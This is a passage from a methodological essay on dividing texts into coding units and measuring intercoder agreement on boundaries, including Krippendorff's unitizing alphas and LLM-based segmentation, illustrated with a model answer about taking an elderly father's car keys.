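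The project's own records gave further cause for doubt. Coders were supposed to mark every unit boundary on the page, but Benoit, Daubler and colleagues (2011) noted in *Coding Instructions and Dataset Description from Manifesto Text Unitization Study* that some manifestos had no such marks, and that in others the number of codes in the margin did not match the number of marked units.

Dividing a text into natural sentences also takes some judgment. In lists, Benoit and colleagues counted each bullet point as a sentence, but not the words introducing the first one. Under that rule, the driving answer would have eleven units instead of twelve, because the lead-in would join the first step. Researchers need to settle a rule like this only once, whereas dividing sentences into ideas takes a new judgment for each sentence.

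Quasi-sentences are still worth keeping because a sentence count depends partly on style. Some writers put several pledges into one sentence where others would use three. The percentages stay the same if a writer packs every topic equally tightly, but they change if a party gives each economic promise its own sentence and lists all its environmental promises in one. Language models could easily differ in the same way. One might give each of the father's options a sentence and put every danger into one long warning, while another did the reverse. A researcher who counted sentences would report this difference in style as a difference in values.

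Continuity also matters, since decades of data use the older unit. Nikolaev and Papay (2025), in *Strategies for political-statement segmentation and labelling in unstructured text*, acknowledge the case for sentences but keep the project's units because they are still widely used.

The disagreement depends largely on what the researcher wants to know. Däubler and colleagues explicitly assume that nobody is interested in differences between individual units, and say that the purpose of coding units is to measure the text as a whole. A researcher who wants a party's general position can usually accept that assumption, but it doesn't work for finding out whether a particular sentence balances productivity against the environment, because a single code for the sentence records only one of the two.

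### Why boundary errors can cancel

Nikolaev and Papay's results indicate how much boundaries matter for each of these purposes. They trained a language model on coded manifestos to divide raw text into statements and label them at the same time. They tested it on 41 countries, each time training only on manifestos from other countries. A statement counted as correct only if its beginning, end and label all matched the project's coding. The score, out of 100, combines precision (the share of the model's statements that were correct) with recall (the share of the project's statements that the model found).

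The model scored 40.7, and 48.6 when Nikolaev and Papay supplied the true boundaries so that it only had to choose the labels. Boundary mistakes lowered the score by about eight points, and wrong labels lowered it far more. The "true" boundaries are only the ones the project's coders chose, and another coder might have chosen differently, as the Australian example shows.

They then used the labels to place each manifesto on the project's left–right scale:

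score = (R − L) / (R + L + O)

Here R is the number of right-leaning statements, L the number of left-leaning ones and O the number of all others. Giving the model the true boundaries considerably improved its coding of individual statements but barely changed its scores for overall positions. The correlation between those scores and the scores from the human codes rose from 0.74 to 0.75.

The formula explains much of this. A manifesto with 30 right-leaning statements, 20 left-leaning ones and 50 others scores 0.10. If the model misses some boundaries and merges neighbouring statements, a tenth of each kind might disappear, leaving 27, 18 and 45. The score is then 9/90, still 0.10. It would fall to zero if all ten lost statements were right-leaning, but missed boundaries will seldom be so one-sided. Many wrong labels don't affect the score either, since confusing two right-leaning codes leaves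 R unchanged.

The kind of mistakes a model makes can matter more than the number. An earlier classifier, which always received the true boundaries, had a score of 44 but a correlation of only 0.73. Nikolaev and Papay infer that their own model's mistakes were less damaging because it less often mistook a left-leaning statement for a neutral or right-leaning one. The contrast was sharper on Bulgarian manifestos, where the general-purpose model Llama 3.1 scored about 25 on exact matches, against about 40 for a model trained for the task, but its left–right scores had a higher correlation (0.62 against 0.45). The Bulgarian results look like an outlier, so they are more useful as a warning than for choosing a model.

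A single model answer has far fewer units in which errors can cancel. Coder 2 assigned four sentences to safety and three to autonomy. If taking the keys and telling the father about it counted as one unit, each value would have three. If sentence 3 were also split into two claims, that driving matters to him and that it keeps him independent, autonomy would lead by four to three. Two defensible changes to the unit boundaries would therefore reverse the result without any change in how the coder judged the values.

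Collecting more answers reduces the effect of boundary errors for some questions but not others. Suppose that in each of 400 answers, boundary errors either add two to autonomy's lead over safety or subtract two, with equal probability. The average lead is then fairly reliable, because the errors mostly cancel and leave a standard error of 2/√400, or 0.1.

But suppose the researcher wants to count the answers in which autonomy prevails. If in 320 answers autonomy really leads by one, and in the other 80 safety leads by one, the errors will reverse about half of the verdicts in each group. Autonomy will appear to prevail in about 200 answers, which is 50% instead of 80%, even though the average lead is still about right. Random errors cancel when the leads are averaged, but they don't cancel here because each answer is reduced to a winner first. A study that counts winners therefore needs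 more accurate boundaries than one that reports average amounts, at least when many answers are close.

Errors that consistently favour one value do not cancel out. If the rules for dividing the text tend to split advice about options into several units but keep each warning as one, the count for autonomy will be too high in every answer, and a larger sample will only make the wrong figure look more precise.

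### Four criteria for choosing a unit

Gorsky and colleagues compared messages and sentences using four criteria: coders should be able to identify the units, the number of units should be manageable, coders should agree on the codes, and the unit should distinguish between the things under study. They credit these criteria to Rourke, Anderson and colleagues (2000), who reviewed 19 studies of online discussions in *Methodological Issues in the Content Analysis of Computer Conference Transcripts*. The list in that review is slightly different. It gives the advantages of using the message as the unit, including that the writer decides where a message ends, and the review discusses agreement on codes separately.

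How easy sentences are to identify depends on the writing. In the Israeli forums, two people dividing the text disagreed on only about 30 of the 3,243 sentences, and they settled those by discussion. Rourke and colleagues found sentences harder to count because their students joined fragments with rows of dots. Paragraphs were also unreliable units, since students used blank lines for purposes other than starting a new idea. The prose in model answers usually has tidy punctuation, so its sentences should be closer to those in the Israeli forums.

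The number of units used to be a serious obstacle. One study in the review averaged 8,680 sentences per transcript, and Gorsky and colleagues estimated that coding by sentence took them nearly five times as much work as coding by message. They advised coding by sentence only for very compelling reasons. The number of units still matters a little when a language model does the labelling, because people have to check a sample of the codes.

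Agreement on codes does not consistently favour large or small units either. Gorsky and colleagues cite a 1978 study by Saris-Gallhofer, Saris and Morton in which coding by word was more reliable than coding by sentence or paragraph. In the forums that Gorsky and colleagues studied, the two units scored almost equally well. In the driving answer, the larger unit scored higher, but only because it concealed two disagreements. A researcher who picks the unit with the highest coefficient may therefore pick the one that records the least information.

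Rourke and colleagues describe "a frustrating negative correlation" between how well a unit discriminates and how easily it can be identified. Anyone can recognise a word or a message, but these may not fit what is being studied. A unit of meaning fits it well, but its boundaries are uncertain. The studies in their review reflect this, since all of those that used messages, paragraphs, sentences or propositions reported some measure of agreement, but five of the nine that used themes reported none.

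For value trade-offs, discrimination probably deserves the most weight. A second answer to the question about the car keys might tell the user to take the keys now and ask the father how he feels afterwards. Its opening and its list could both mention autonomy and safety, so presence scoring by section would give it the same marks as the original, although the two answers give opposite advice about which value comes first. Sentence codes might also miss this difference, because the second answer could have just as many sentences for each value. The answers differ in the order of the steps and in the condition attached to taking the keys, so a coder has to record those as well.

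## Rules for dividing a text, and whether to divide before coding

Once a researcher has chosen a unit, coders still need rules for finding it in a text. Two coders looking for "units of meaning" in the answer about the car keys might easily divide its list differently.

Researchers have often left such differences unmeasured. *Content Analysis: What Are They Talking About?* (Strijbos, Martens and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 31 conference papers on computer-supported group learning. Nine did not make their unit clear. Thirteen used units smaller than a message, such as arguments or propositions, and none of the thirteen reported how well coders agreed on where those units began and ended.

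### Units of meaning that coders could not agree on

Strijbos and colleagues had run into the problem in their own work. They were studying distance-learning students who wrote policy reports in groups of four and communicated only by email. Half of the groups had assigned roles, and the team had to count statements to find out whether roles reduced the amount of writing about who should do what and when.

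The researchers first tried the unit of meaning, which was standard in their field, on emails from a law course. Two coders with half an hour's training divided 20 emails and agreed on 41% of the segments. Two others, with two hours' training, coded 20 emails that an investigator had already divided, and reached a kappa of 0.30. The researchers then had coders divide and code emails from the policy course at the same time, but kappa rose only to 0.45.

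The team first suspected the codes but later put most of the blame on what they call unit boundary overlap. Suppose one coder marks sentences 6 and 7 of the driving answer as a unit about autonomy and starts a unit about safety at sentence 8, while another includes sentence 8 in the autonomy unit and starts the safety unit at sentence 9. Sentence 8 then has two different codes, although neither coder considered it separately.

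This diagnosis doesn't explain all the results. The coders who reached 0.30 worked on identical segments, so their boundaries could not overlap. Either the codes were unclear or the segments were large enough to contain several topics, and the team's later changes addressed both possibilities.

Their new unit was a sentence, or a part of a compound sentence that makes sense by itself. Coders first divide the text at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. Within a sentence, they split at a comma, colon, dash, bracket or "and" only if the parts on both sides could stand alone as sentences. They may mentally rearrange the words to test this, but may not add a missing verb. They never separate a condition from what depends on it. They attach an introductory phrase of two or three words to the next sentence, but treat a full introductory sentence as its own segment. If at least half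 of the points in a list could stand alone, each point is a segment. Otherwise, the whole list is one segment.

| What the coders did | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Divided into units of meaning | 20 emails | 41% |
| Coded units that an investigator had marked | 20 emails | kappa 0.30 |
| Divided and coded together | Emails from the policy course | kappa 0.45 |
| Divided under the new rules | 40 emails | 79.3–85.4% |
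| Divided after three additions to the rules | 50 emails | 85.5–88.1% |
| Divided English text under the new rules | 65 forum messages | 87.5–91.4% |
| Coded the new segments | Three samples of 40 or 50 messages | kappa about 0.60 for 18 codes, 0.70 for five broader ones |

The improvement in dividing is convincing. Practice can't explain it, because the coders in the first test of the new rules had no training and only a page or two of written instructions. But part of the improvement was easy to achieve, since the writers placed the full stops themselves and coders can hardly disagree about those, whereas dividing compound sentences requires hard decisions.

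Smaller units may have improved the coding, but these results can't isolate their effect. Between the early and late kappas, the team also revised the codes eleven times and increased training from two hours to about twenty. Even the final kappa of 0.60 would be too low for tentative conclusions by the customary thresholds for alpha.

### Why agreement has two values

The new results are ranges because Strijbos and colleagues calculated agreement separately as a share of each coder's segments. If one coder marks two segments, the other marks three, and only one segment matches, agreement is 50% for the first coder and 33% for the second.

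The same thing happens in the driving list. Suppose Coder 1 joins sentences 9 and 10, giving four segments in the five numbered steps, and Coder 2 keeps all five apart. They share three segments, which is 75% of Coder 1's and 60% of Coder 2's. A researcher who reported only one figure could choose the higher one. An older formula of Holsti's, which Rourke and colleagues quote for agreement on codes, divides twice the number of matches by the sum of the two coders' totals. Here it would give 6/9, or 67%.

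Reporting both values also shows which coder divides the text more finely. Judging by the percentages from the first test of the new rules, one coder marked about 8% more segments than the other. Neither value corrects for chance agreement. Correcting for it requires a coefficient designed for boundaries.

### Whether boundaries can be independent of the codes

Strijbos and colleagues wanted anyone to be able to divide a text without knowing the codes. In their example, the sentence "I went to the beach" would get no code in a study of how students coordinate their work, but the researchers thought coders should still mark it as a segment because it means something.

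Other researchers think this misunderstands what a unit is. The education researcher France Henri, who introduced the unit of meaning to the study of online discussions, wrote that it is "lodged in meaning" and that asking whether it should be a word, a sentence or a paragraph is useless. Soares and Pinto likewise hold that content analysts always divide text by its meaning, even when their units coincide with sentences. *Codebook-Injected Dialogue Segmentation for Multi-Utterance Constructs Annotation* (Lee, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version of this view, a method that uses the codebook to divide a dialogue when codes cover several utterances.

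The driving answer gives this side a reasonable argument, because the correct unit in sentence 9 can't be identified until the researcher has said what the codes are for. A researcher counting recommended actions would use "take the keys" as the unit, but one studying value trade-offs would also have to include the "if" clause.

Kurasaki (2000), in *Intercoder Reliability for Validating Conclusions Drawn from Open-Ended Interview Data*, objects to dividing an interview before coding because the researcher who does so has already interpreted it and may have removed context needed to understand a passage. So she let three coders mark passages as they coded interviews with third-generation Japanese Americans. To measure agreement, she picked ten random lines on each of 20 pages and checked whether the coders had used the same themes there. Average agreement across 17 themes was 0.90.

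But she counted a theme as present if a coder had applied it anywhere within five lines above or below the chosen line. This tolerance is sensible for rambling speech, in which one coder may include a preamble that another leaves out, but it also hides the differences in where coders set boundaries, which her method allows. Even a tolerance of one sentence would hide a disagreement in the driving answer. Coder 2 labels sentence 10 "safety" and Coder 1 doesn't, but they would appear to agree about safety at sentence 10 because both label sentence 9 "safety".

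Kurasaki checked the boundaries separately by comparing the number and length of the segments each coder marked. The coders marked 32, 30 and 29 segments, with average lengths of about 18, 18 and 23 lines, and she found no significant difference in length. These figures could be similar even if the coders had marked quite different passages.

Strijbos and colleagues reply that even if units depend on codes, a study has to report agreement on both boundaries and codes, because two independent coders can still differ on both. If coders divide and code the text at the same time, the study should at least report how much of the text fell into overlapping segments with different codes. This reply does not refute Henri's claim about what a unit is, but it shows that the claim does not justify leaving agreement on boundaries unmeasured.

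A researcher can also take a middle position by writing the rules for dividing with the codes in mind and then having coders apply them without thinking about the codes. Someone studying trade-offs would decide in advance to keep every "if" attached to its advice, and a coder could follow that rule without knowing that the study was about autonomy and safety. This also removes a source of bias, because a coder who divides and codes together, and who finds autonomy everywhere, can raise its count by splitting the passages about it. *Dialogue Act Modeling for Automatic Tagging and Recognition of Conversational Speech* (2000) takes a similar practical approach, dividing conversations into utterances before labelling them while granting that the two tasks depend on each other.

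Dividing first causes a problem when one idea extends over several segments. In *Methodological issues in developing a multi-dimensional coding procedure for small group chat*, Strijbos and Stahl (2007) studied students who solved mathematics problems in an online chat. They used the chat line as their unit because the writer decides where it ends, but students often spread one request over two or three lines. In these cases, they gave the main line its code and marked the others as a "setup" or an "extension" of it. Linking lines also takes judgment. When coders recorded which earlier line each line belonged to or answered, 72% of their links were the same.

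### Letting one expert mark the units

Campbell, Quincy and colleagues (2013), in *Coding In-depth Semistructured Interviews*, tried to avoid disagreements over where passages begin and end by having one person choose all the boundaries. They were applying 60 codes to 101 long interviews with people at think tanks and government research units. When two people marked passages independently, one tended to mark a single paragraph where the other also included the two or three before it, which made it hard to tell whether their codes agreed.

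The lead investigator, who knew the subject best, therefore marked and coded an interview, then gave his assistant a copy with the codes removed but the passages still bracketed. This let them compare codes for the same passages. Agreement eventually levelled off at 54% for all the codes and 65% for the nine main ones. Discussion raised these figures to 96% and 97%, but that shows only that two colleagues could settle their differences. In the disagreements they resolved, the assistant deferred to the investigator 69% of the time.

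This procedure does not test the boundaries, since nobody knows whether a second expert would have drawn the same brackets. The assistant can also infer from the brackets where the expert found something. If Coder 1 bracketed the driving answer, sentence 8, on lifts and deliveries, would be bracketed, and Coder 2 might feel obliged to find a value there. If Coder 2 did the bracketing, sentence 8 would have no bracket, and Coder 1 could not label it "autonomy". Either way, their labels might not show that they disagree about sentence 8.

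Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that brackets might inflate agreement, but doubt that this happened in their project. They suggest having the same two people code one interview twice, once with narrow brackets and once with wide ones. If a project has two experts, both could also mark the same interview and compare boundaries. A simpler precaution is to divide the whole text, including the passages that would otherwise fall between brackets, so that coders can't take a bracket as a sign that a passage matters.

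### Proposed rules for formatted answers

Published rules for emails and interviews cover only some of the formatting in model answers. The rules below are original proposals, partly adapted from Strijbos and colleagues, and nobody has yet tried them with real coders. They call for dividing the answer into small segments, recording how the segments are connected, and deciding what to count after coding.

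| Part of the answer | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Heading | Make it a segment and mark it as a heading. Treat a bold phrase on a line of its own the same way. |
| Lead-in to a list | Make it a segment and link it to every item it introduces. Leave it uncoded if it is not a full sentence. |
| Bullets and nested bullets | Make each item at least one segment, even if it has no verb. Link each sub-bullet to its main bullet. |
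| Table cell | Make each cell a segment and link it to its row and column headings. |
| Compound sentence | Split at "and", a semicolon or a dash if both parts could stand alone without added words. |
| Conditional or qualified sentence | Never split at "if", "unless", "until", "although" or "but". |
| Bold text in a paragraph or item | Join an opening bold phrase to the sentence after it. Make a full bold sentence a segment and mark it as a summary if it sums up the advice. |
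| Conclusion | Make each sentence a segment. Link it to an earlier one as a repeat only if it adds no condition, reason or ranking. |

A sub-bullet with the same code as its main bullet adds nothing to the count, and neither does the second part of a split sentence if it has the same code as the first.

Sentences 5 to 10 of the driving answer are an easy test.

| Sentence | Segments | Deciding point |
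|---|---|---|
| 5. Leads in to the steps | 1, linked to sentences 6–10 | It is a lead-in |
| 6. Ask him how he feels about driving | 1 | Nothing to split |
| 7. Arrange a driving assessment | 1 | Nothing to split |
| 8. Line up lifts and deliveries | 1 | "Deliveries" can't stand alone |
| 9. If he fails and keeps driving, take the keys | 1 | "If" holds the sentence together |
| 10. Tell him that you did it, and why | 1 | "Why" can't stand alone |

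The result is six segments, one for each sentence. The two coders would still disagree about sentences 7, 8 and 10, because they disagree about what a driving assessment is for, and rules for dividing a text can't resolve that.

A harder test is to keep the advice and change the formatting. Suppose sentence 8 has three sub-bullets, for lifts from a neighbour, a taxi account and grocery deliveries, and "If he fails and keeps driving:" has become a separate lead-in, with "Take the keys" and "Tell him that you did it, and why" beneath it. The passage now has ten segments. If Coder 1 labels the new sub-bullets "autonomy", the list has six autonomy segments instead of three. The counting rule brings the autonomy count back to three, with one each for safety and honesty, as before.

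An earlier draft of the counting rule merged any items under the same lead-in that shared a code. It failed this test because Coder 2 labels both final steps "safety", so the new layout would have reduced two safety segments to one. The present rule merges a sub-bullet only with a main bullet that has the same code. A bare condition has no code, so the two steps under it remain separate segments.

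The rule for lead-ins differs from that of Strijbos and colleagues, who add an incomplete lead-in to the first item. In the reformatted list, that would keep the "if" with "take the keys" but separate it from the next step. Their rule for lists also works poorly when a model writes in noun phrases. A phrase like "a driving assessment" can't stand alone the way "arrange a driving assessment" can, so a list of five such phrases would become a single segment containing several values.

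Wording causes a similar problem within sentences. "He values his independence, but take the keys" and "Although he values his independence, take the keys" express the same priority, but a rule that splits a sentence wherever both parts could stand alone would divide only the first. Keeping both sentences whole preserves the trade-off, but a segment may involve two values, so the coding manual needs a rule for coding such segments.

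The first version of the rule for headings made a heading a segment only if it had a verb. This would rightly have excluded "Next steps", but it would also have excluded "Safety first", which ranks safety above other values. An exception for headings that mention a value would have made the division of the text depend on the codes. It is simpler to make every heading a segment and report the results with and without headings.

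A table's layout affects how often each value is counted, and no boundary rule can correct this. If a model compares four options under the columns "His independence" and "Risk of a crash", the table has four cells for autonomy and four for safety, whatever the answer recommends. Researchers should therefore report counts from tables separately.

The rule for conclusions is the weakest. Suppose the answer ended with "Start with a conversation, and keep the keys as a last resort." The first half repeats sentence 6. The second half resembles sentence 9 but calls taking the keys a last resort, which the list only implies through its order. The proposed rule would count the second half as new because it adds a ranking. Another coder might reasonably call it a repeat, so a study would have to measure agreement on these links, as Strijbos and Stahl did. A bold summary at the top raises the same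 difficulty, because the coder reads the ranking before the advice it ranks.

### Telling a language model to divide without coding

A language model could apply such rules to thousands of answers if its instructions kept dividing separate from coding. *EJAI* (Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt that does this. The paper evaluates EJAI, a system that combines a map, documents and a chatbot to help residents examine proposals for data centres. Fifteen people talked through their reasoning as they used different versions of the system. GPT-5.4 mini divided the transcripts into units, and GPT-5.4 then proposed codes under a separate prompt.

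The first prompt tells the model to do "segmentation only" and not to assign the study's codes. At each possible boundary, the model checks first for a change of speaker, then for a change in what the participant is doing, and then for new information that starts a new episode. A new sentence or a newly mentioned statistic is not enough to start a new unit. "The wastewater level is very high, so that's concerning" stays whole because the reaction belongs with the information that prompted it. If the participant goes on to check what residents have said, a new unit begins. When in doubt, the model should choose the finer division if both parts still make sense alone.

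The rules for dividing the text are less separate from the codes than the instruction suggests. The prompt lists the move from doubting a claim to checking it as a boundary, and the codebook has separate codes for doubted and verified claims. The prompt also lists taking or revising a position, which is another code. The codes have shaped the rules, but the model doesn't assign codes while it divides the text. This is probably the right arrangement for a study of value trade-offs.

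Prompts that ask only for complete thoughts give less control. *Neo-Grounded Theory* (2025) describes one that instructs DeepSeek-V3.1 to divide interviews into units of 50 to 200 words, each with a single thought, experience or observation. The driving answer has about 240 words, so it would yield two to four units, most of which would have to combine several pieces of advice. Models can now take in millions of tokens at once, so a text no longer needs dividing just to make it fit. But according to *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026), too much extraneous material in a unit can still mislead both human and machine coders.

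The transcripts consist of numbered caption fragments, and the most useful feature of the EJAI prompt is that the model returns only the numbers at which new units start, with a short reason for each. Because the model doesn't reproduce the text, it can't change it. Another EJAI prompt, for checking facts in the chatbot's answers, has a model rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone. That is reasonable for fact-checking, but it risks losing a condition, as does rewriting a text into propositions.

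To adapt the method to formatted answers, a program would first cut the text wherever the rules might allow a boundary, including at each "and", and number the pieces. The pieces have to be this small because a model that returns only numbers can't place a boundary inside a piece. The model would then receive the rules for dividing, but no list of values, and return the number of each segment's first piece, along with the segment's type and links. For sentence 9, it would have to join "If he fails" to "and keeps driving, take the keys".

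The output still needs checking against the original. A program can confirm that every number exists and appears in order, then rebuild the segments and test whether they reproduce the answer exactly when joined. This comparison is essential if a model returns text instead of numbers, because the model may correct a spelling, shorten a warning or drop a conclusion that seems repetitive, and the codes would then describe a slightly different answer.

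An exact match shows that no words have changed, but the boundaries may still be in the wrong places. One of the EJAI researchers reviewed every segment, which would catch obvious mistakes. However, a reviewer who sees the model's boundaries may accept some they would not have drawn, much as Campbell's assistant may have been influenced by the brackets. To find out whether the division is reproducible, someone has to divide a sample of the answers from an unmarked copy.

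## Measuring agreement on where units begin and end

Few studies report how well their coders agreed on boundaries, and Krippendorff attributes this mainly to a lack of suitable measures. Several now exist, and they can give very different results for the same two codings. For example, suppose the two imaginary coders of the driving answer mark off their own units instead of labelling every sentence, and each treats neighbouring sentences with the same code as one unit. Their codes stay the same, and each coder ends up with five units.

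| Coder | Units, with sentence numbers | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Coder 1 | autonomy 2–3, safety 4, autonomy 6–8, safety 9, honesty 10 | 1, 5, 11–12 |
| Coder 2 | autonomy 2–3, safety 4, autonomy 6, safety 7, safety 9–10 | 1, 5, 8, 11–12 |

### Same number of units, different units

Harold Guetzkow proposed the first index of agreement on units in 1950. It divides the difference between the two coders' counts by their sum, so 0 means no disagreement. In this example, the index is (5 − 5) / (5 + 5) = 0, although the coders share only two units, autonomy in sentences 2–3 and safety in sentence 4. Krippendorff objects that the index does not show what the coders counted. It does show when one coder divides a text more finely than the other. Kurasaki's comparison of the number and length of segments also showed this, and it had the same weakness.

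Counting exact matches is stricter. The coders marked five units each and two match exactly, so Holsti's formula gives (2 × 2)/(5 + 5), or 40%. But this method counts Coder 1's safety unit in sentence 9 and Coder 2's in sentences 9–10 as a complete miss, even though they overlap, and it doesn't correct for chance agreement.

Ordinary kappa and alpha correct for chance, but they require a list of items that both coders have judged, and no such list exists when coders choose their own units. For example, Coder 1's autonomy unit in sentences 6–8 overlaps with an autonomy unit, a safety unit and a gap in Coder 2's coding, and none of these is its obvious counterpart.

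One way around this is to list every place where a boundary could go and record whether each coder put one there. Coder 1 has seven boundaries (counting those between units and gaps) and Coder 2 has eight. They share six, and three more have only one coder's support. The trouble is that somebody has to decide what counts as a possible place. Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, pointed out that kappa for the same boundaries would change if a researcher calculated it over clause boundaries, then word boundaries, then the boundaries between speech sounds. The driving answer has about 240 words and perhaps 1,400 characters, which gives these results:

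| Possible places for a boundary | Number | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between sentences | 11 | 73% | 0.38 |
| Between words | 239 | 99% | 0.79 |
| Between characters | about 1,400 | 99.8% | 0.80 |

A researcher would discard these data if kappa were calculated by sentence, but the same data reach the customary standard for reliability when it is calculated by character. Kappa rises because the larger lists of possible boundaries add hundreds of places, such as the middle of a word, where neither coder would put a boundary, and each of these counts as an agreement. Chance agreement also rises, but not by enough to cancel the effect.

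Carletta advises choosing a sensible base and keeping it the same across studies. For model answers, the sensible base is the set of places where the rules for dividing the text allow a boundary. The base has eleven places if coders may only split between sentences, and a few more if they may also split at "and". When a program first cuts the text into numbered pieces for a language model to join, as described earlier, the gaps between those pieces are the possible boundaries.

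Where no base seems natural, Carletta would accept a simpler ratio, the number of boundaries both coders placed divided by the number that at least one placed. For the driving answer this is 6/9, or 67%, whatever the base. This ratio does not correct for chance agreement.

Researchers sometimes avoid comparing boundaries by giving every character the code of the unit it belongs to and calculating ordinary alpha over the characters. *Multi-Source (Pre-)Training for Cross-Domain Measurement, Unit and Context Extraction* (2023) did this for a dataset in which annotators marked numerical values, their units of measurement, and what the writer measured. Agreement on values and units of measurement was always close to 1. Agreement on the rest fell in the third of five rounds, mainly because the annotators had different ideas of how long the name of a measured property should be. After they resolved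 this, alpha rose above 0.67 and stayed there.

So the method does detect disagreements about length. Its weakness is that a coder's single decision about a long passage produces hundreds of character labels. This may not change alpha much (in the driving answer it is 0.65 by sentence and 0.64 by word), but a confidence interval that treats the characters as independent will be far too narrow.

### Deriving the unitizing alpha

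Krippendorff's unitizing alphas compare lengths of text. The one closest to ordinary alpha, which Krippendorff writes as uα, compares how much text has the same label in both codings with how much would by chance. Gaps between units count as a label. Length can be any whole-number count, and counting sentences is convenient here.

| Label | Coder 1 | Coder 2 | Pooled length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 4 | 5 | 9 |
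| Autonomy | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Safety | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Honesty | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 24 |

The observed disagreement is

Dₒ = 1 − Σℓcc / ℓ

where ℓ is the total pooled length and ℓcc is the length on which both coders used label c, counted once for each coder. The coders gave nine sentences the same label, which makes 18 of the 24 pooled sentences, so Dₒ = 1 − 18/24 = 0.25.

The expected disagreement is how often two pieces of the pooled text would differ if someone drew them at random:

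Dₑ = (ℓ² − Σℓc²) / (ℓ² − ΣL² − G)

Here ℓc is the pooled length of label c, each L is the length of one coded unit, and G is the total length of the gaps.

The formula comes from counting pairs. The 24 pooled sentences can form 24², or 576, ordered pairs. In 9² + 8² + 6² + 1² = 182 of these, both sentences have the same label. The remaining 394 pairs have different labels, and 394 is the numerator of the fraction.

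The bottom starts from the same 576 pairs but leaves out some that would be meaningless. A coded unit is one decision by one coder, and pairing it with itself says nothing about agreement. A unit of three sentences accounts for 3² = 9 such pairs. For Coder 1 these squares add up to 4 + 1 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 16, and for Coder 2 to 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 11, so ΣL² is 27. Krippendorff does not treat a gap as a coherent whole, so each of its sentences only avoids being paired with itself. That removes nine more pairs, one for every sentence in a gap. The bottom of the fraction is 576 − 27 − 9 = 540, and

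Dₑ = 394 / 540 = 0.730

α = 1 − 0.25 / 0.730 = 0.66

Ordinary alpha for the twelve sentences was 0.65. The two values are close because they use the same observed disagreement and differ only in how they estimate the disagreement expected by chance. If every unit were one sentence long, the denominator would be 24 × 23 = 552 and the two values would be identical.

Unlike kappa for boundaries, this coefficient hardly depends on the measure of length. If every sentence had twenty words and the researcher measured in words, alpha would be 0.65 instead of 0.66. But real sentences vary in length, so measuring in words would make long sentences count for more than short ones.

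### Separating relevance from codes

The same calculation with only two labels, "relevant" and "gap", measures how well coders agree on which text to code. They disagree only on sentence 8, the lifts and deliveries, which Coder 1 coded and Coder 2 left blank. It accounts for two of the 24 pooled sentences, so the observed disagreement is 0.083. The pool has 9 sentences in gaps and 15 in units, so 2 × 9 × 15 = 270 pairs differ, and the expected disagreement is 270/540 = 0.5. Alpha is 1 − 0.083/0.5 = 0.83.

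The drop from 0.83 to 0.66 shows that these coders mostly agree on which sentences involve a value, and that more of their disagreement is about which value it is. A researcher improving the coding manual should therefore start with the definitions of autonomy, safety and honesty and leave the rule for gaps until later.

This is only a hint, because it rests on twelve sentences. If Coder 2 had also left the driving assessment blank, the coefficient for relevance would have fallen to 0.68, and the advice would have been less clear.

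A more serious limitation is that uα depends mainly on labels and very little on how the text is divided into units. Suppose both coders label sentences 6 to 8 "autonomy", but one marks a single unit and the other marks three. Their labels match throughout, so the observed disagreement is zero. Krippendorff acknowledges that adding up lengths in this way loses the contiguity of the units, so contiguity affects only the estimate of chance. This matters if a study reports how many units serve each value, because uα can be 1 even when one coder counts three times as many autonomy units as the other.

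### Keeping units whole

Krippendorff has another coefficient, Uα, for researchers who need the units themselves to match. It assigns a difference to every pair of overlapping units from different coders. If the codes match, the difference is the length that only one of the two units covers. If they don't, the difference also includes the length of the overlap. A unit that lies entirely within the other coder's gap adds a difference of twice its length. Text that both coders left blank has no effect.

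| Coder 1 | Coder 2 | Difference, in sentences |
|---|---|---|
| autonomy 2–3 | autonomy 2–3 | 0 |
| safety 4 | safety 4 | 0 |
| autonomy 6–8 | autonomy 6 | 2 |
| autonomy 6–8 | safety 7 | 3 |
| safety 9 | safety 9–10 | 1 |
| honesty 10 | safety 9–10 | 2 |

The average difference is 8/6, or 1.33. To find the difference expected by chance, Krippendorff imagines sliding any two units past each other and recording the difference at each step. For units of lengths a and b, the average is (a² + b²) / (a + b) if they have the same code and (a² + b² + ab) / (a + b) if they don't. He then divides the sum of the numerators for all pairs of units by the sum of the denominators. For the ten units here this gives 610/270, or 2.26, so Uα is 1 − 1.33/2.26 = 0.41.

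This is much lower than 0.66 because the four sentences that both coders left blank no longer raise the score, and the long autonomy unit counts as a disagreement twice, once for each smaller unit it overlaps.

The last member of the family, cuα, excludes all text that either coder left blank and measures only how well the codes match on the rest. In the driving answer, both coders coded the same seven sentences but gave different codes to two of them. For this answer, cuα is 0.55, about the same as ordinary alpha on those seven sentences (0.53).

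In Krippendorff's worked example, two coders marked nine units on a text of length 76, with ten gaps around them. Comparing this example with the driving answer shows how differently the four coefficients can behave.

| What the coefficient compares | Krippendorff's example | Driving answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole units and their codes (Uα) | 0.488 | 0.41 |
| Labels on all the text, including gaps (uα) | 0.343 | 0.66 |
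| Relevant text against gaps | 0.337 | 0.83 |
| Codes on text that both coders coded (cuα) | 0.459 | 0.55 |

Krippendorff calls the agreement in his example unacceptable by any standard. Its lowest value is for relevance, so those coders would need a clearer rule about what to mark before working on the codes. For the driving answer, the codes would need work before the rule about what to mark. Uα is the highest of the four coefficients in one column and the lowest in the other, which is a good reason to choose a coefficient before seeing the results.

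The first printing of the third edition of Krippendorff's textbook contains a unitizing coefficient that he later withdrew, so researchers who take a formula from the book need to know which printing they have. His first unitizing coefficient, from 1995, was so complicated that few people used it, and the one in that printing was a simpler version. Stéphane Bouvry, Yann Mathet and Antoine Widlöcher of the University of Caen then ran many tests with artificial data and found that the simpler version failed to respond to some disagreements as it should. Krippendorff replaced it with the coefficients described here.

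### Traps in calculating the coefficients

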